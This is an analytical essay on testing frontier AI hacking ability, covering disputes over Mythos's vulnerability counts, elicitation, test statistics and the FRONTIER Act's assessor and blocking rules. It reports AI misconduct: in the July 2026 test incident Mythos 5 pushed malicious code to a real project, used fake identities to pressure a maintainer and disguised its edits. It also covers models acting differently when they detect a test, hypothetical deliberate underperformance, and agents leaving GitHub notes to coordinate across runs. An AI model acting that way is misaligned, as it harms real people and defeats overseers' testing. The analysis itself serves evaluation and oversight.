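In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on the programme that gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos for defence. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic had separately used Mythos to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these 6,202 flaws. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be as serious as claimed.

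A review by outside firms is much better evidence than a company's own count. But Anthropic applied the review's 62.4% rate to all 6,202 reports and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. That projection is reliable only if the reviewed reports were typical. If reviewers had started with the most convincing ones, the rest would contain more mistakes. Anthropic also cautions on its public dashboard that the software's maintainers may decide not to fix a flaw counted as real, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code.

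Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, checked Anthropic's public ledger when the programme was nearly five months old. He found that only 2,736 of 26,153 reported findings had reached the ledger, and 202 of those were marked as fixed (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's dashboard meanwhile showed 421 flaws fixed, more than twice the number in the ledger.

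Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that over 91% of reviewed findings are real, because the ledger lists more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. The ledger can't settle the question. The 247 are 9% of all entries, which is about what we would expect if Anthropic's figure were right. Their share of entries with a final outcome is much higher, at 55%, but withdrawing a report takes much less time than fixing a flaw, so withdrawn findings reach a final outcome sooner. Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger because it comes from the maintainers, who know how people use their software.

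Governments could check such claims earlier without publishing any flaws. For example, Anthropic could have let AISI's staff choose 100 of the 6,202 reports at random, which would have stopped the company from steering reviewers towards its best examples. If 90 of the 100 had proved real, the share of real flaws among all the reports would very likely have been between 84% and 96%, and AISI could have published that range in April.

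### Repeating the findings with other models

Sceptics tried to show that cheaper models could have found the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that all eight models it tried, including a very small one, detected a flaw Anthropic had showcased in the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE sells a competing system for finding flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that AISLE had told the models which code to examine and hinted at what kind of flaw to look for.

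In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), David and Gervais of University College London describe a fairer test on six flaws linked to Mythos. They gave three models the right file but no hints about the flaw, and allowed each model three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 in none.

The FreeBSD flaw that AISLE used was also the easiest of the six flaws. It accounts for four of the six successes, and David and Gervais describe it as the most direct. No model found the OpenBSD flaw in nine attempts, although AISLE reported that a small model had worked out most of it with help. The hints in AISLE's test therefore seem to explain much of the models' success there.

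David and Gervais's results don't prove that only Mythos could find these flaws. They limited each stage of an attempt to 15 minutes, while Anthropic ran its search of OpenBSD a thousand times, at a cost of nearly $20,000. They also call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list belongs to Opus 4, from May 2025, so their comparison may be less current than it looks.

Better software around a weaker model can close some of the gap. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a tool that scans whole codebases, and reports that small models using it found the FreeBSD flaw without anyone selecting the code for them. *Code-Augur* (2026) presents an agent that used the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro to find a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL, first reported by Mythos, for $1.39. But these researchers already knew there was something to find. Carlini and colleagues make the same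 point about their own work. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but they say this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which of the thousand runs would succeed.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and separated two abilities that the debate had often confused. It combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had seen little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos, which was considerably weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

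Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Suppose a company spends $10,000 on an older model and finds ten flaws, then spends $1 million on Mythos and finds 200. It has found twenty times as many flaws, but the cost per flaw has risen from $1,000 to $5,000. To measure how much of the increase is due to the model rather than the extra spending, someone would have to give both models the same budget and the same code.

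Results from curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, support some of the doubts. Mythos reported five problems in curl, one of which was confirmed as a minor flaw. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier AI tools. But those tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left for any model to find. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos was probably better mainly at avoiding false alarms and identifying which flaws mattered.

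The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, went further and called it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence. His complaint that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details was fair, at least in June. Nobody in this dispute has measured uplift to attackers, which would require comparing people's attacks with and without Mythos.

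### Reasons to exaggerate and to play down

A developer can gain from making a model sound dangerous. If Tarn announces that Heron can break into anything, the claim attracts investors, security customers and ministers' attention. Schneier pointed out that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were also excellent publicity. The warnings can still be true, and AISI independently found that Mythos was a step up from earlier models.

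The incentive reverses once a high score has legal consequences. If crossing a threshold delays Heron's release by a month, Tarn has a reason to test it briefly, report its uplift over the best rival model and describe a statistically insignificant result as reassuring. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a company can make a model look safer by reporting only tests done with its safeguards on. They note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx.

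A company can make a bold claim in its sales brochure and a cautious one in its report to the regulator at the same time, so officials should compare the two. A rule could also require Tarn to state before a test what result would count as dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report whether they did this, and to let an independent body vouch for details too sensitive to publish. They wrote their standard for chemical and biological tests but expect it to extend easily to hacking.

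Critics have commercial interests too. AISLE benefits if customers believe that cheap models with good software are enough, and VulnCheck benefits if customers want independent data. Both published figures that others can check, which matters more than their motives.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Reports of real attacks may not settle the questions about uplift that trials leave open. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. The daily rate had risen about eightfold. On 5 December the FBI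 warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

This is strong evidence that attacks increased, and fairly good evidence that AI contributed. The British agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This is consistent with the example of a gang that tries to attack ten hospitals instead of one. Much of the uplift may have come from extra attempts, which a trial that measures success per attempt would miss.

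Identifying which model was responsible is much harder. A hospital's records show commands arriving on its network, but commands written by Heron may look like those written by a rival model or a person. Developers can search their own customers' accounts for misuse. But the British agency reported that attackers were using cheap open models, which run on the attackers' own machines. It also reported that they were using illicitly resold access, which hides the real user. RAND also saw one AI agent continue from where a different model had broken in, so a single attack may involve several models.

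The timing of the rise in reported breaches is also weak evidence of its cause. The rise began just as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but the open-weight Kimi K3 had been available since July, and attackers were building better tools around older models. Organisations may also have reported more breaches because they were watching more closely.

Even perfect records would not show what attackers would have done without the model. Suppose attacks on hospitals rise from 20 a month to 50 after Heron's release. Investigators find signs of AI in 15 of the 30 extra attacks and trace five of those to Heron. If the attackers could have carried out four of the five with a free model, Heron added one attack. Tarn might therefore report one added attack when a newspaper reports 30. An official can observe the increase and perhaps trace the five attacks to Heron, but has to estimate how many of them the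 attackers could have carried out without it.

Aguirre and colleagues want developers and security analysts to build a shared database linking misuse of AI to malicious activity. That would help count the five if attackers used closed models and companies shared what they knew. It would help less with open-weight models, because their use leaves no records with the developer.

### What defenders gain

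Defenders can use the same models, and RAND notes that tests of attacking ability don't measure how much defenders gain. The best evidence on those gains comes from early access to Mythos. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 large American organisations that had the model with Chinese and Russian technology companies that Anthropic's terms excluded. Relative to the excluded companies, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed in their software, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

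Much of the fall in the share of flaws that attackers exploited follows from the larger number of flaws disclosed. If companies disclosed 1,000 flaws in some period and attackers exploited 14 of them, the share would be 1.4%. If companies later disclosed 2,500 and attackers still exploited 14, the share would drop to about 0.6%. In Mosk's comparison with large companies outside China, the number of exploited flaws did not change, so publishing the extra flaws did not lead to more attacks, as some had feared. It is less clear whether finding those flaws prevented any attacks, because attackers might never have discovered them.

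Outside researchers who sell their findings to software companies also changed which code they searched. Those who had worked only on the code of companies with access to Mythos reported 57% fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached organisations without access.

Mosk lists several reasons for caution. Anthropic chose the companies, Chinese companies follow different disclosure rules, and public records don't show whether users installed the fixes. A hospital that has not updated its software gains nothing from a fix, and may be worse off if attackers learn from it. The study also measures the effect of a head start, during which attackers had no access to Mythos, and provides little evidence about what happens once both sides have a model that good.

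Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, as earlier tools for finding software flaws did, but accept that attackers could have the advantage for a while. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, is more pessimistic. It argues that if the best AI stays expensive to run, defenders may not be able to afford to check everything they own, while an attacker can spend the same money on one weak spot. Prices have fallen quickly since then, which weakens that argument. But fixing a flaw still takes people, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they can't keep up.

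An estimate of net uplift has to subtract the defenders' gains, so it can be zero even when some defenders are worse off. Suppose criminals attack 100 hospitals and succeed at 20. After Heron's release, 60 hospitals use it to repair their networks, and attacks on them now succeed only 10% of the time, or at six hospitals. The other 40 can't afford the staff to do the same, and attacks on them succeed 35% of the time, or at 14 hospitals. The total is still 20, so Heron's net uplift is zero, but patients at the 40 poorer hospitals face nearly twice the risk they did before.

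## What testers need, and how a test can miss a capability

A hacking score depends on the testers' tools and time as well as on the model. If Tarn gives a government team a chat window and five working days, the team may find that Heron can't take over a hospital network, even though a gang with better tools and a month may be able to use it to do so.

### What the developer has to hand over

Testers need a model close to the one customers will get, because an early version can be much weaker. Sceptics who judged Mythos by its first results discovered this. But if Tarn waits until Heron is finished to share it, testers lose much of the time before release. They could start on an early version and repeat the most revealing tests on the final one.

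They also need a version of Heron with its safeguards reduced, ordinary hacking software for it to use, and enough computing power for long attempts to finish. Tarn's own test results help too, because the government's team can compare them with its own. If Tarn's engineers got Heron to break into seven of ten simulated hospitals and the government's team managed only two, the team knows it is missing something.

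CAISI and AISI get some of the items on this list because developers agree to provide them. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 also allow testing in classified settings, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI can switch off the filters developers use to block hacking.

AISI could easily lose this access. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. An official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1, the second model in a month that it had not submitted. The administration then dropped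 the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, more than half of a 30-day testing period. A British law requiring access might not have prevented the interruption, since Anthropic would then have faced contradictory demands from two governments.

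The FRONTIER Act's July text would give licensed assessors a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, as far as they reasonably need them. A developer that refused could pay up to $1 million a day, and the assessor would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. On paper, this is broader than the access either institute gets. But the access clause in the U.S. House of Representatives text does not mention a computing budget or a version of the model without safeguards. Tarn could argue that an assessor judging its risk management needs only the version of Heron that customers use. The Commerce Department could, and probably should, settle this in its rules on minimum requirements for assessments.

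Even testers with generous access rely on the developer's honesty. Tarn could submit one version of Heron and release another. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline. It recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

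### Why a test can read too low

Elicitation is testers' term for the work of bringing out a model's full ability. It includes writing good instructions, supplying tools, giving the model enough time to work, and sometimes training it further. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, and testers can't detect the problem from the score alone.

Refusals are one source of error, because a model that refuses a task provides little evidence about how it would have carried it out. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the work. Suppose Heron refuses six of ten break-ins and completes three of the other four. Its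 score is three out of ten if refusals count as failures and three out of four if they are excluded, so testers should publish both figures.

Limits on time and computing can matter even more. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network in all 12 of its runs, but the fastest run took 5.3 hours and the median 15.4. If AISI had stopped every run at a fixed time, the same runs would have produced very different scores:

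| Time limit per run | Runs that would have succeeded |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0 of 12 |
| 15.4 hours | About 6 of 12 |
| The time AISI allowed | 12 of 12 |

A model that knew about a shorter limit might have worked faster, so its scores under a real five-hour limit might have been somewhat higher. Still, a tester in a hurry could have reported that one of the most capable hacking models was harmless. Testers should at least match the budget of the attacker they have in mind. The gang in the hospital example could afford dozens of full runs, so a test that stops each run after $20 of computing does not measure what the gang could do.

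A score can also come to understate a model's capability after the test. Once Heron is on sale, programmers will build better tools around it, and an attacker in June may get much more out of it than testers could in January. RAND's experience with its hacking trial gives some idea of how fast this can happen. An AI agent quickly solved challenges that had defeated people using chatbots, although part of that change came from newer models. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and treat the finding as expired once an assumption fails.

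Under the FRONTIER Act's version of this rule, an assessor who concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for instance because new abilities have emerged, must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order a new assessment at any time. Both provisions depend on somebody noticing the change, so assessors would need to keep trying new tools on old models.

Testers have only begun to agree on how much elicitation is enough. An international network of ten public testing bodies, including CAISI and AISI, finished its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

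### Models that recognise a test

Some models show signs of treating a situation as a test, and may behave differently when they do. A model might also score below its real ability because of how it responds to being tested. If Heron could take over seven of ten hospital networks but deliberately failed half of its attempts, its average score would drop to 3.5, which is still above a cut-off of three but below a cut-off of five.

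Improvements in behaviour are hard to interpret when a model can recognise a test. When AISI (2026) replayed a scenario in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could mean that they are better behaved or that they are better at spotting a test.

Models also make the opposite mistake of treating real people as part of a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results.

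Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even when it would be convenient for a developer to dismiss it because the model "knew" nothing was real. This seems right, given how poor the model's reasons were. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on tests of biased reasoning and of willingness to probe boundaries, and discusses how hard it is to build tests that predict how a model will behave in real use.

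A low hacking score is less reassuring if the model may have recognised the test or underperformed on it. A high score is still credible, because recognising that a well-defended network is a simulation doesn't help a model break into it, unless that leads the model to a shortcut. Officials should therefore demand more evidence for a low score than for a high one.

### Why a test can read too high

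A model can score well without having the ability that testers want to measure. It may have seen the answers in training or, as CAISI found with some hacking puzzles, looked them up during the test. It may also get help from an earlier attempt. In AISI's July 2026 tests, an agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left there. Later agents found and used them. If one of those agents had then solved the challenge, AISI might have credited it with an earlier agent's work.

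Easy test conditions also raise scores. In a recent example, a setup error in Zero Energy let models skip the outer defences. Tests usually have no human defenders either. A model that succeeds seven times out of ten against a simulated hospital with nobody watching the network may succeed much less often against a real one with a night shift that disconnects suspicious machines.

Developers should have a quick way to challenge an inflated score. If Tarn can show that Heron got into three of its seven hospitals through a password the testers accidentally left exposed, officials can fix those networks and repeat the tests on them. To show this, Tarn would need the records of Heron's attempts, which officials will be reluctant to share if they want to keep the tasks secret.

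### What ten failures prove

Suppose Heron attempts a harder range ten times and fails every time. Tarn would like to announce that Heron cannot do it. The result supports only an upper limit on Heron's success rate, p. If the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)^10. The limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

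Ten failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds 26% of the time. If the true rate were 10%, Heron would fail all ten attempts in about 35% of such tests. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent tries would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of succeeding at least once.

More runs bring the limit down slowly. The last column of the table below shows how an attacker would do if the true success rate equaled the limit.

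| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still compatible | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |

If each run took as much time and money as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost about $50,000, which is cheap for a government. Running them one after another would take more than six months, but a team that could run ten at a time would finish in under three weeks.

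The attacker's figures assume that results vary by chance from one try to the next. If Heron lacks a skill that a particular network demands, it will fail there 20 times out of 20, and testers who ran it 300 times on that network would learn little about any other. A gang can get round this by trying other hospitals. Testers should therefore spread their runs over many different networks, though building them takes much longer than running them. In a real attack, a clumsy attempt may also alert the defenders, and a test without defenders leaves that out.

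Testers can learn more from failures by looking at how far each attempt got. Ten failed runs are fairly reassuring if none got past the first step, but a warning if all of them reached the last one.

### The incident of July 2026

Testing a model's hacking ability can itself put people at risk. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. It had switched off the developers' hacking filters and given the models internet access so they could download tools. Such access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

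In one run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files, some containing harmful code. A maintainer rejected the submission, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

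| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 |

If each of the five models had about nine runs, the zero in the last row is still compatible with any one of them misbehaving up to 28% of the time.

AISI stresses that the models did not escape from their test environment, because it had deliberately given them internet access. Its staff had also misconfigured some tasks, so a model could wrongly conclude that there was no solution within the rules. The misconfiguration cannot fully explain the behaviour, because Mythos 5 sometimes did the same with correct instructions. Nobody had told it to leave real people alone, an instruction that earlier models had not seemed to need. AISI admits that it did not reassess the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

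AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most of its work around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During the pause, it tightened its control of internet access and set up live monitoring of tests. It also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic describes another case, in which a misconfigured outside test environment exposed its models to the open internet.

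A testing law has to allow for pauses like this one. AISI's lasted about two months, twice the 30 days in Trump's June order. If a British law had let developers release their models after a fixed 30-day testing period, some could have gone on sale without the riskiest tests. Legislators could let testers suspend the testing period after a serious accident, up to a maximum length so that a developer does not wait indefinitely because of somebody else's mistake. A second approved laboratory that could take over the work would be better still.

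Testing a model without internet access is safer, but it may understate what the model could do for a real attacker, who would have that access. AISI could provide copies of the tools and websites the model is likely to need, but it would have to guess which ones. Some loss of realism is worth accepting for safety, provided testers state what they left out.

### Government staff or private assessors

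The FRONTIER Act would use two kinds of private examiner, while CAISI and AISI use mainly public employees.

| | Government staff | Licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act | Compliance auditors in the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The government | The developer, among licence holders | The developer |
| What they judge | Mainly what the model can do | Whether the company controls catastrophic risk adequately | Whether the company follows its own plan |
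| Access | What the developer agrees to give | Unredacted material, on request | What the audit needs, but the developer can forbid notes and copies |
| Who receives the report | Officials | The developer and the Under Secretary at the same time | The developer, which later sends officials a redacted copy |

Government staff don't depend on Tarn for income, and they can use classified knowledge of how foreign hackers work. But they face political pressure, and where access is voluntary they have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers. That position is sensible for a body that needs developers to invite it in, but a hospital might prefer a tester that doesn't need an invitation.

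An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays is in the weakest position. The FRONTIER Act forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract may still be lenient. Licensed assessors would face much the same temptation, because Tarn would pick its assessor from the list. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and new ways of paying auditors. The Commerce Department could simply assign the assessors and charge developers for them. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover registration costs, so a second fee would not be unusual.

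### The FRONTIER Act's licences

To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with the technology. Commerce would write the detailed rules on conflicts of interest, including disclosure of assessors' sources of funding. If Commerce defines independence strictly, it might exclude Irregular, which has the experience an assessor needs but counts AI developers among its clients.

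Each assessor would report at least every six months. Tarn would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the assessor would have another seven to judge whether the fixes were adequate. Sending the report to Tarn and the government at the same time is a good feature of the bill, because Tarn could not bargain over the wording before officials saw it.

Commerce would have to revoke the licence of an assessor that lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or let its methods become obsolete. It would also have to do so if a model the assessor had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the assessor had identified the weakness, recommended a sufficient remedy and been ignored. This rule gives assessors a strong reason to report weaknesses, but it may also tempt them to list every conceivable one to avoid blame for any failure.

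The threat of losing a licence would have to be assessors' main incentive to be careful, because the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would take the job, since one hospital disaster could bankrupt them. But the clause would protect careless assessors as fully as diligent ones. Congress could instead cap damages for negligence and require assessors to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to examine the assessors' work.

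Applicants also don't have to explain in their plans how they would contain a model during tests, although Commerce could require this by regulation. Leaving it out would be strange after AISI's experience, since every new assessor that tests models with their safeguards off is another place where such an accident could happen.

### Too few testers, and too many secrets

Qualified testers are scarce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector, but warn against stretching them over too many tasks. They also cite a figure of 12,500 jobs in Britain's AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems of every kind. The number of people who can build a realistic hospital network and get the most out of a frontier model in it must be far smaller.

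How serious the shortage is depends on the law. About five companies would need licensed assessors under the FRONTIER Act, so two reports a year from each would total ten. A rule requiring approval before every release could need far more. GovAI counted 375 releases by four developers in eight years, or about 47 a year, although many of those models would not have been advanced enough to need a test.

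The FRONTIER Act allows for the possibility that assessors will not be ready. The largest developers would have to hire one within a year of Commerce licensing the first organisation with room for a client. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. Congress's audit office would report to legislators every year on how many assessors there were and how independent they appeared. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities, plus a body that audits the auditors. A firm that is good at testing models' hacking abilities could then qualify for that work without expertise in biology. The bill partly achieves this by letting assessors subcontract to specialists, who must follow the same rules.

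Tarn also does not want anyone to copy Heron's parameters, and the testers do not want Tarn to see their tasks. If Heron runs on Tarn's servers, Tarn may be able to record everything the testers ask. If Tarn delivers a copy to the government, thieves have a second place to steal it from. A secure site that neither side controls alone might satisfy both, but setting it up would take some of the testing period unless the two sides did it in advance.

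*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting a few audit team members view the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or using AI to summarise documents that the company will not share directly. Both would work better for checking Tarn's records than for testing Heron, because testers need to run the model on their own networks. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer impose security rules on licensed assessors only if the rules are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Compliance auditors get less protection, and Tarn could require them to do all their reading at its offices and take no copies away.

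The public would see a summary and a redacted version of each assessment. Tarn could black out trade secrets, security details and its methods of preventing misuse, but it would have to describe and justify what it removed. Federal officials could demand the full text, and they or participating state attorneys general could request a review of any redaction that seemed too broad. A hospital manager reading the public version might learn that the assessor had found a weakness in Heron's safeguards, but not what it was.

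## What the government may do after a test

Suppose government testers finish testing Tarn's model Heron two weeks before its planned release. With its safeguards off, Heron took over seven of ten simulated hospital networks. A trial with novices was less clear. They succeeded 60% of the time with Heron and 45% with a free open-weight model, but each group had only 40 people, so the gap could well be luck. The testers call Heron dangerous, and Tarn replies that it adds little to what criminals can already download.

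### From a warning to a refusal

Officials could respond in several ways, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | What it would mean for Heron | Cost if Heron adds little danger |
|---|---|---|
| Share the results | Tarn's engineers learn which attacks worked | Almost none |
| Warn operators of critical systems | Hospitals repair the weaknesses Heron used | Staff time |
| Require safeguards | Tarn checks customers' identities and blocks more hacking requests | Some lost customers and some refused security work |
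| Limit the release | Only vetted defenders can use Heron | Much of Heron's early revenue |
| Delay | Nobody outside Tarn gets Heron for a fixed period | A late launch, and defenders wait too |
| Suspend | Tarn switches off a model people already use | Customers lose a tool they rely on |
| Refuse a licence | Heron stays off the market until Tarn changes it or wins an appeal | Possibly the whole investment |

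A cheap measure needs less evidence than an expensive one. Let C be the cost of a measure, L the harm it would prevent if Heron really is dangerous, and p the probability that it is. The measure is worth taking if:

p > C / L

If a warning costs hospitals $3 million in staff time and could prevent $100 million of harm, officials should send it if they think the chance that Heron is dangerous is above 3%. If a 45-day delay costs Tarn and its customers $300 million and could prevent $1 billion of harm, officials need to be more than 30% sure. Real officials would have to guess at these sums, but the trial would easily justify a warning. The case for a delay is much less clear.

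The stronger measures need legal authority, and the US government has already used some of them on disputed evidence. In June 2026, days after the release of Claude Fable 5, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that officials had learned that people could bypass Claude Fable 5's safeguards. DIGIT reports that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the bypassed model found a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. If so, the demonstration showed that the safeguards could fail, but it did not show that attackers gained anything new as a result.

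### An order from the Commerce Secretary

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary the blocking power. The procedure described here comes from the July text, but Trahan's revised version keeps that power.

The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the U.S. House of Representatives text defines as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things:

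- help someone develop or release a weapon, including a "cyber weapon", in a way that is not publicly available
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit a crime such as theft or extortion, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Tarn would argue that most of Heron's help with cyber weapons is publicly available, since a free model already gets novices to 45%. Another clause weakens that argument, because it excuses a model for giving out information only if people can get it from a source "other than a foundation model". A rival AI model does not seem to count. The Secretary could also rely on the rule about unsupervised cyberattacks, which requires no comparison with other tools and fits the evidence better, since Heron took over the seven networks by itself.

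Tarn's best defence may be that no danger is impending, because nobody has identified a gang that plans to use Heron. The bill does not specify how close a danger must be to count as "impending".

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Tarn normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both by explaining in writing that the danger is too close to wait. If the Secretary serves the order on 1 March, Tarn has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The order lapses by 15 April unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. A final order issued that day would last 90 days, until 14 July, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly by making a new finding each time.

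At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it to mean information that supports a reasonable belief, which is well short of proof. The Secretary can also choose the hearing officer.

Tarn cannot challenge a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds. It can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the judge may set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The judge would mainly ask whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons, so with respectable evidence on both sides, the order would probably stand. Breaking the order could cost Tarn $10 million a day, and anyone who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

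The Senate bill under negotiation in September would likewise let a company challenge a block in federal court, Stan reports.

An emergency order can be narrow. It could limit Heron to vetted defenders, forbid Tarn from publishing its weights (the model's parameters), or apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. But the Secretary needs the same finding for every order, so requiring identity checks would take as much evidence as banning Heron outright. Congress could allow milder orders on weaker evidence.

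The bill also gives the Secretary an odd incentive not to publish methods for judging these risks. A final order must include a technical assessment applying those methods only if the Secretary has published them.

### A judge's permission

Anthropic's draft bill would make the Commerce Department persuade a judge in Washington before it could block a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The bill's death and damage figures are close to those in the FRONTIER Act. Bot Mutiny reports that the risk must be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

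Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, argues that the bill's effect will depend on its definitions, the burden of proof, the meaning of "imminent" and who may apply to the court. Heron's case supports this argument. In most American civil cases, the side that brings the case must show that its claim is more likely true than not. If that standard applied, Commerce would have to convince the judge that Heron probably creates an imminent risk of catastrophe. A trial result that cannot distinguish Heron from a free model would help Tarn, and Commerce could easily lose.

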